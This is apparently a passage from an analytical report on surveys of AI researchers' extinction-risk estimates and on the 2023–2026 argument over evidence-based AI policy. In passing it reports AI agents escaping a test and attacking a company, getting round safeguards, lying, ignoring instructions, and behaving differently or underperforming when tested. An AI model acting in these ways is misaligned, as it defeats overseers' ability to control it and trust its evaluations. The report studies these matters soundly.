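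The question behind the last column did change. The 2016 survey asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and 20% for "extremely good". From 2022, AI Impacts also asked directly for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent answering that question might be thinking of extinction or of a future in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them.

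AI Impacts divides its questions among respondents, so only 149 people answered the direct question in 2022, and 1,321 did in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by pointing out that everyone who finished the survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other.

### How a small shift doubled the median

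The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average answer rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can jump like this because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 52 of 100 researchers say 5% or less and 48 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If three of them then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although the other 97 have not changed their minds.

Something similar probably happened here. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024, the share was 51% for the three direct wordings together. Opinion had moved towards concern, but reporting that researchers now think extinction is twice as likely would be misleading.

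The 2024 answers also predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, the 30% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. AI Impacts had not asked the same question, so the poll cannot show whether that summer's events changed researchers' views.

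### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance:

| Round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
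| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2024, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were 56 years apart. This is odd because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap appears in every round, but they suggest possible causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one. Some may also have imagined employers replacing everyone, although the question was about feasibility.

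The form of the answer also affects the forecast. In 2023, half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 50%, and their combined answer for every task was 17 years. The other half gave the chance for fixed numbers of years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. AI Impacts weights the two forms equally because it does not know which is more accurate.

The extinction questions have similar problems. In 2023 the median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or disempowerment by any route, but 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause. Loss of control is only one possible route, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts randomly assigned different respondents to each version, so the groups should have held similar views. Perhaps describing how a danger would happen makes it seem more likely.

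Respondents also gave lower figures when they had to consider good outcomes too. On average, they put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 9% in the question with five outcomes, but put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 16.2% when asked about it directly. Anyone who counts disempowerment as extremely bad should have given at least as high a figure in the five-outcome question, especially as it told people to assume that very capable AI would exist.

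In a study Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, roughly the gap between 5% and one in 20 million, depending on how they were asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers may give steadier answers because they work with numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. But the four AI Impacts wordings are too similar to show that researchers' answers would stay about the same in a different format.

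### The people who did not reply

Ninety per cent of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply. If *r* is the share who replied and *m* is the share of those who hold some view, the share of all invitees who hold it must lie between *rm*, if nobody else does, and *rm* + (1 − *r*), if everybody else does. With a response rate of 10%, and 51% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the limits are

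$$0.10 \times 0.51 = 5.1\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.051 + 0.90 = 95.1\%.$$

So without an assumption about the people who didn't respond, the survey cannot show whether a small minority or nearly everyone holds this view. At the 2023 response rate of 15%, the range would have been only slightly narrower, from 8% to 93%.

Both limits are implausible, because they require everyone who stayed silent to think the same way. Suppose a sceptic believes that only a quarter of all invitees would give at least 10%. The share *x* among the silent must then satisfy

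$$0.051 + 0.90x = 0.25, \quad \text{so} \quad x \approx 22\%.$$

Researchers who did not reply would have to hold the view less than half as often as those who did. This is possible if people who find the subject silly ignore the survey. A reader commenting on a forum summary of the 2023 results by Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that many AI researchers are not worried about AI risk and may never have opened the questionnaire.

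In 2023 AI Impacts sensibly described the survey only vaguely in its invitations, promised anonymity and offered each participant $50. Researchers who don't know the survey's subject can't decline because of it, and some who find it dull will answer for the money, though by the fourth round some invitees probably recognised the survey. Grace and colleagues also looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to change the results much. But these checks mostly rely on facts available for everyone on the list, such as where they studied or how much they have published, and two researchers with identical careers may still disagree about extinction.

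A better remedy would be to choose a few hundred nonrespondents at random and follow up with phone calls and larger payments. Suppose 80% of them answered, and 40% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Their answers would represent 72% of all invitees (0.9 × 0.8), leaving 18% unknown. The share of all invitees who would give at least a 10% chance would then be between about 34% and 52%, plus or minus sampling error. Following up with 300 nonrespondents would therefore be more useful than recruiting another 2,000 volunteers.

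The invitation list leaves out people who don't publish at the chosen venues. AI Impacts thinks the list probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most capable models, because these companies now publish less at those venues.

### Who counts as an expert

Who is surveyed can matter more than the response rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimism about what the field can achieve. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked people who had chosen to attend nearly the same extinction question as the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey.

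Experts on AI are also not necessarily experts on forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament with 169 participants. About half were specialists in various dangers, and the others were "superforecasters" with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions. They spent months exchanging arguments, and the organisers rewarded people for persuading others. The results appeared in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023):

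| Event by 2100 | Median AI specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The debate barely narrowed the gap between the groups' forecasts. The institute then picked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them study the question for another eight weeks. By the end, the median probability given for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The two groups knew each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case cannot explain the difference.

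AI has surprised superforecasters more than it has surprised the specialists, which weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower figures because of their past accuracy. In 2022, the specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard in July 2025. Underestimating progress in mathematics doesn't prove that a forecaster has also underestimated the chance of extinction.

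By 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The same panel estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity. A *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr, which treats the institute's surveys as the best available attempt at an answer, concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but the odds are still worrying.

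Usefully, the panel asks many questions about the next few years, so the institute can score the panelists as the outcomes become known. No one can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 early enough for the score to be useful.

### What worries researchers most, and why they disagree

A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results because, as Portfolio points out, a researcher can consider an extreme risk far from negligible and still worry more about other problems.

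The AI Impacts respondents also put more familiar harms first. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Grace and colleagues acknowledge, about the same question in 2023, that respondents might rate a scenario as concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. A standards committee can therefore use the ranking to choose its subjects, but not to determine how much protection each one needs.

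Experts may disagree partly because some are less familiar with the arguments. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources or staying switched on. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with such ideas.

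Field's result suggests that teaching researchers about AI safety would make them more worried, but it may instead be that worried people have more reason to read about the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics are a counterexample to the first explanation, because their views changed little after eight weeks of study. 78% of Field's participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means that many participants who had never encountered the standard arguments thought the subject worth attention.

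### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In late 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts from several countries about 24 risks. The results appeared in June 2026 in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study used the Delphi method with three rounds, so some participants may have moved towards the group's view out of conformity.

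The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of reaching this level by 2030 if people carried on as usual. With practical precautions, they still put five risks above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

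The definition covers events of very different severity. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so a similar financial loss from AI would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. This may be why environmental harm and unemployment are on the list. An expert who expects AI to put many people out of work could easily foresee $100 billion in losses without expecting any deaths.

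It is also wrong to add up the risks. Eighteen risks of 10% each would add up to 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

But the 18 catastrophes are not independent, and they overlap. Suppose two companies race to release a new model and skip some safety tests, and criminals then use the model to shut down a country's banks. That event could count under competition between developers, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. If all 18 catastrophes were the same event under different names, the chance of at least one would be only 10%. The individual figures do not show where the total falls between 10% and 85%.

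Newspapers can easily make the opposite mistake. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm, as though they had given a single figure for AI as a whole. The experts put the chance of each of eighteen separate risks above 10%, so the chance that at least one of them occurs must also be above 10%.

The difference between the two scenarios is more useful for standards. The experts thought that practical precautions would bring 13 of the 18 risks below 10%. This is an opinion about mostly untried precautions, and it doesn't show which ones would be effective. But it suggests that experts can be uncertain about the danger and still have a view on whether precautions would help. The participants assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governing bodies, including standards organisations.

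### Signed statements

Some experts have made their views public by signing open letters. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

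Signatures are evidence that serious people hold a view, and they carry more personal commitment than anonymous survey responses. But they can't show how common the view is, because nobody knows how many people read the statement and chose not to sign. Even a survey with a 10% response rate has a known number of invitations. The statement's wording is also broad enough that someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign.

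Statements that ask for something specific are more informative. In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and many others signed one that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental work. They wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. Sceptics of regulation instead want a consensus that AI is dangerous before governments restrict it. Nothing in the surveys suggests that either consensus is close, so whichever side has to show one would probably lose for now.

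Company leaders' statements need more careful interpretation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Altman agreed, according to SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Although executives who ask for limits on their own business seem to be speaking against their interest, a slowdown that applied to every company would hurt each one less than stopping alone, and it could protect the firms already in the lead.

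Interviews with individual researchers have the same weakness as signatures. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and had released 12 of the interviews by autumn 2026. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda at no less than 10%. Palisade says the sample is unrepresentative. It found people through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed to speak had views they wanted to share.

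### More agreement on precautions than on the danger

Experts agree much more when surveys ask what AI developers should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 92 experts at leading AI companies, universities and campaign groups, and 51 replied. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 proposed safety practices. About 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict unsafe uses and hire people to attack it in search of weaknesses.

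Non-response matters far less for this result. For example, 50 of the 51 respondents supported outside audits, so 54% of those invited would be in favour even if all 41 people who did not reply were opposed. The selection of experts is a bigger problem. Schuett and colleagues chose people who already worked on these questions, and a random sample of AI researchers might be less supportive. Many of the practices are also easy to support because the survey did not specify how strict they should be. An outside audit could mean paying an auditor for two days or opening the company's records for six months.

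Broader samples support a similar but less specific conclusion, that many researchers want the field to give AI safety a higher priority. The AI Impacts survey found that 47% of machine-learning researchers held this view in 2016, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% for 2019. AI Impacts found 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. But researchers disagree about slowing AI down. In 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if progress were faster, 34% if it were slower and 29% if it stayed at its current speed.

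In a 2023 survey, most respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome like extinction, yet 55% of respondents thought concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Perhaps they thought the public worries about the wrong things, such as robots that hate people.

### What the numbers can support

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Hanania concludes from the spread of the 2024 answers that the field cannot agree on anything. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. One reader replied that a 2% chance of extinction calls for much the same response as a 17% chance, which is to try to make the risk far smaller.

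Whether governments should use such probabilities at all is disputed, but the break-even rule from the fire doors shows how far each of them is right. A precaution against AI catastrophe would usually remove only part of the risk. If it prevents a fraction *f* of a loss *L* and costs *C*, it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{fL}.$$

Suppose a testing requirement would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.5%. At least three-quarters of the 2024 respondents gave a higher figure, so they should support the requirement if they accept the estimates of its cost and effect. If a long pause in development were worthwhile only above 20%, fewer than half of them would support it. Hanania's reader is therefore right about the testing requirement, though Hanania is right that the experts would be split over the pause.

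Another of Hanania's readers pointed out a problem with using low estimates of AI risk to argue against regulation. Some optimists may expect AI to go well *because* governments will regulate it. If they estimated a 1% risk on that assumption, a government that treated the figure as a reason not to regulate would make the estimate wrong. Surveys could avoid this by asking for two estimates, one with specified rules and one without, much as the Delphi study did with its two scenarios.

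None of these surveys could supply a numerical safety limit. The radiation committees could calculate a dose limit because they had an estimate of the extra cancer risk per rem, even though they had extrapolated it from high doses. AI Impacts asks about the total danger from all future AI, so its surveys don't measure how much danger one model adds. A median of 10% would not help a standards committee decide which score on a hacking test should trigger extra protection.

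The committee could ask computer security experts a narrower question, such as how much a model with a given score would increase the number of successful attacks on hospitals in a year. It could then compare their answers with the results of attacks under controlled conditions. The experts would probably disagree at first, but unlike a forecast of extinction, their estimates could be tested before the standard took effect.

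## The argument over evidence and AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Surveys have produced many estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and researchers disagree about whether governments should act on them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not. They accept forecasting as an academic activity and as a help to private companies, but they object to using the results to justify laws.

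### Whether a guess can justify a law

A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons as well as an estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models.

Forecasters usually justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither helps to judge whether developers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory. For asteroids, scientists use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often larger ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests to help estimate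 how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Forecasters of AI extinction are left with personal judgement, and well-informed people's estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

A good track record does not show that a forecaster can accurately estimate the chance of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly. The other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Their scores are almost identical, because very rare events make up a small part of any record and the penalty for overestimating them is tiny. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under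 another. Under the first rule, the penalty for underestimating also has no limit. A forecaster's score can never recover if an event she gave zero probability happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numerical forecasts let the public see who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree on this point, and would let governments use forecasts of test scores or economic effects because forecasters can build up a record on them. The two sides still disagree about whether skill on those questions carries over to predicting extinction, and nobody has shown that it does.

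Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers raised the harder objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is difficult to see how they can be confident about a policy's effect on it. They answer a related criticism by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't reduce the danger. They still want governments to act, and they favour policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

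### Strong evidence for strong measures

In September 2024, 17 researchers, including Bommasani, Arora and Narayanan, took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They consider extreme risks worth studying, but want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They do not define the phrase, though it presumably covers measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. They also complain that nobody has solid evidence for the computing power thresholds at which European and American rules begin to apply to a model.

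Much of their programme is about gathering evidence. They want developers to disclose more, laboratories to test models for dangerous abilities, and someone to record the harm models cause after release. They suggest a public register of capable models might help.

Their most useful idea is a blueprint that sets out in advance how to respond if certain conditions arise. For example, it might require a developer to limit a model to vetted users once the model can break into typical hospital software without help. An expert who thinks this will happen within a year and one who thinks it never will can both accept the rule. Such a rule works only if somebody is measuring the right thing and the warning sign appears before the damage does.

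All 17 authors and three others published a successor in *Science* in July 2025. It added that policy should speed up evidence gathering as well as follow the evidence. The three new authors had all worked on a report for the governor of California, who had recently had to decide how much evidence an AI law needed.

### A veto in California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

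Opponents argued that nobody had seen such harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, five days after the 17 researchers published their article. He wrote that California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

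He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not ask for a scientific consensus. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also said that the bill ignored whether people were using a system for something risky. More agreement about the chance of catastrophe would not have answered these objections, because they were about the bill's threshold for coverage.

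The veto also blocked the bill's provisions for audits and incident reports, which would have produced evidence. Lack of evidence was a much weaker objection to these provisions than to the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It was a fair objection to the ban because a court would have had little evidence for deciding what "unreasonable" meant.

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three experts to help develop rules for the state. One was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had just signed the call for evidence-based policy. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, which compared AI with earlier industries. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public, and the group took this as a reason to require openness and outside checks. It also cited the early internet as an example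 of how hard it is to add security to a technology once everyone depends on it.

The group also defined evidence more broadly than the letter from Congress did. It counted simulations, laboratory tests and historical experience as well as harm that has already happened, and pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. It recommended disclosure, whistleblower protection, independent testing and incident reporting, and the legislature later drew on this advice for a law, SB 53.

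The comparison with tobacco holds only in part. By the 1960s cigarette companies had evidence of a disease that was killing their customers. An AI company may have worrying test results, but it has no hidden proof that a future system will cause a catastrophe. Disclosure would therefore settle less about AI than it could have about cigarettes, though it would let outsiders argue from the same results as the developers.

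### When waiting keeps evidence from being gathered

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that demands too much evidence makes that evidence harder to get. The companies that build AI systems decide what to publish about them. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, although other developers could have learned from one.

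Companies can benefit legally from not writing down possible defects. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that if an engineer describes a possible defect in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. They also point out that a good safety record may be weak evidence of safety when failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

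Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and *process* regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because such rules help people find out what they don't know.

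They list 15 such measures, including registers of advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine. Britain had adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

One objection is that the 15 measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what the measures require. Another objection is that the reports would lead to stricter rules. They answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Their answer to the second objection is strong. They are less convincing when they call the downside of registering a model practically negligible, because that is true of a registration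 form but not of all 15 measures. An outside audit takes money and staff, and may expose secrets worth stealing. The documents are also useful as evidence only if someone competent reads them.

Casper and colleagues suspect that some calls for more evidence are meant to delay regulation. They print three unattributed statements that the evidence does not yet justify action, and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from the letter to Newsom. The statements are strikingly similar, but this is little evidence of an intent to delay, because people say the same thing when the evidence really is weak, as opponents of the saccharin ban could have in 1977.

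They also found that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the original article did not list, including ties to Meta and several AI start-ups. A note added later disclosed that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The article should have disclosed these ties from the start. But, as with R. A. Fisher and the tobacco companies, a conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully and does not refute it.

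The two groups disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both want more disclosure, testing and incident reporting, and both are cautious about strict limits adopted without enough evidence. But Casper and colleagues want governments to compel disclosure now. The 17 researchers mostly recommended further study of what developers should disclose and to whom, so a reluctant government could follow their advice while doing little.

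### Cotra's defence of slow science

Ajeya Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger of AI catastrophe, which she takes more seriously, but she is sympathetic to their case for keeping speculation out of policy. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even though some are true. Scientists likewise insist on published methods, repeated experiments and criticism from colleagues. These norms slow them down but let people with very different starting beliefs accept the same result. Cotra thinks that if governments relaxed these norms, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful rules for AI.

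Cotra also thinks that these norms could get people killed. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and by her reckoning a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. There is much less time to reach one on AI. In 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers and found that AI tools from early that year seemed to make them slightly slower. When Cotra's colleagues at METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on rather than risk having to work without AI.

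Even so, she thinks researchers could agree in time. AI changes so fast that it keeps producing new things to study, and there are now thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating or getting round safeguards to finish a task. She does not expect the evidence to be as strong as that on smoking, and she does not estimate how likely researchers are to agree soon enough.

Agreement will probably come much sooner on some questions than on others. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes how developers set new models to look for security flaws, and within a few weeks the models found many that people had missed, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Sceptics can check results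 like these, so nobody needs a survey to establish that AI models can find such flaws. But the number of bugs found does not show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from the models.

Some kinds of evidence are getting harder to collect. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and may behave better or perform worse than usual when tested. Researchers could therefore get reassuring results from many safety tests and still not know how a model would behave outside the laboratory.

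### Bodies that summarise evidence and bodies that seek agreement

Bommasani divides the work that leads to consensus into producing evidence, summarising it, and getting scientists to agree on what it means. Suppose five trials of a safety method give conflicting results. A summary describes all five and explains how they differ. To reach agreement, scientists have to argue over which trial design deserves the most trust, and some have to change their minds.

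The International AI Safety Report is a summary that governments commissioned at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio's team published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Its writers use sources they judge to be of high quality, even if no journal has reviewed them, because waiting for journals would make the report out of date. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, but governments that wait may have no time left to prepare.

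The 2026 edition found that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. The companies acted without proof that the models were dangerous. The edition also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

The United Nations set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres announced that the General Assembly had confirmed them, according to SpaceDaily. Like the IPCC, the panel may inform policy but not recommend it, and UN News (2026) calls its role "scientific rather than regulatory". Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

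The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. They also listed questions they could not answer with confidence. For example, AI is making it easier for non-experts to develop biological agents, but researchers poorly understand how large the danger is. Governments and companies already use more than forty types of instrument to govern AI, yet they rarely measure whether these work. This is awkward for everyone in the argument, because evidence about precautions is as limited as evidence about some of the dangers.

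The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" among the panel's 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. They agreed to let the text stand, and most of the world's AI researchers had no part in that agreement. The report also doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, because Bengio leads one body and co-chairs the other, at least four more panel members worked on the 2025 safety report, and the panel cites the 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma.

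Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to seek agreement across the field, because neither the safety report nor the AI summits can do it. He proposes a permanent working group, a section of the conference for papers that try to settle disputes, and public debates with audience surveys before and after. He would start with technical questions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed which tests those are. They also disagree about whether computing power is a good way to decide which models a rule should cover.

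| Body | What it does | Whose agreement it shows |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises evidence | Existing agreement among researchers, where its writers find any |
| UN scientific panel | Summarises evidence and reports disagreements | Its 40 members, in broad terms |
| NeurIPS, as Bommasani proposes | Would seek agreement through debate | Researchers who take part |

Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. His two examples are well chosen because experiments could help settle both questions. A more serious difficulty is that AI companies pay for much of NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could handle this with the conflict-of-interest rules it already uses for reviewing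 papers. Those rules let a reviewer step aside from a single paper, but this would be harder to do for a rule on testing, which would affect nearly every company represented at the conference.

The pace of AI progress is another problem for scientific consensus. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, the length would grow roughly three- to eightfold between annual reports. Over the five years or so between IPCC reports, it would grow about 380-fold even at the slower rate. A slow consensus process may therefore suit questions about method, such as how to tell whether a model has recognised a test, better than questions about what the latest model can do.

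### How much agreement a standard needs

The break-even rule for fire doors shows when disagreement about AI risk affects a decision. Suppose a testing standard costs developers $0.1 billion a year. It guards against an accident that would do $100 billion in damage, and it would avert 30% of that damage. The standard pays for itself if the yearly probability *p* of the accident satisfies

$$p > \frac{0.1}{0.3 \times 100} \approx 0.33\%.$$

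| Estimated chance each year | Expected damage averted each year | Gain after paying for the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 1% | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 0.1% | $0.03 billion | –$0.07 billion |

People who estimate 5% and 1% should both want the standard, and only the person who estimates 0.1% should oppose it.

This assumes that the standard works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the committee has chosen the wrong test. The standard would then avert nothing, and would cost a further $1 billion a year by keeping useful products off the market. Over ten years a good standard costs $1 billion and a bad one costs $11 billion, so the expected cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = $3 billion. The expected damage averted is 0.8 × 10 × 30*p*, or 240*p*. The break-even probability becomes

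$$p = \frac{3}{240} = 1.25\%.$$

The person who estimated 1% should now oppose the standard. But if officials remove a bad standard after a two-year review, the mistake costs $2.2 billion instead of $11 billion, and the break-even point falls to about 0.52%. That person would then support the standard again, provided they trust officials to act faster than Congress did over the saccharin label.

Waiting can be worthwhile if research will soon show how large the danger is. Take the working standard again, and suppose that the yearly chance of the accident is either 1% or zero, with even odds. The standard gains $0.2 billion a year if the danger is real and loses $0.1 billion if it is not. These are the expected gains over ten years:

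| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way to repeal it | $0.5 billion |
| Wait two years for research that gives the answer | $0.8 billion |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, then adopt | $0.4 billion |
| Adopt now, learn the answer in two years and repeal if there is no danger | $0.9 billion |

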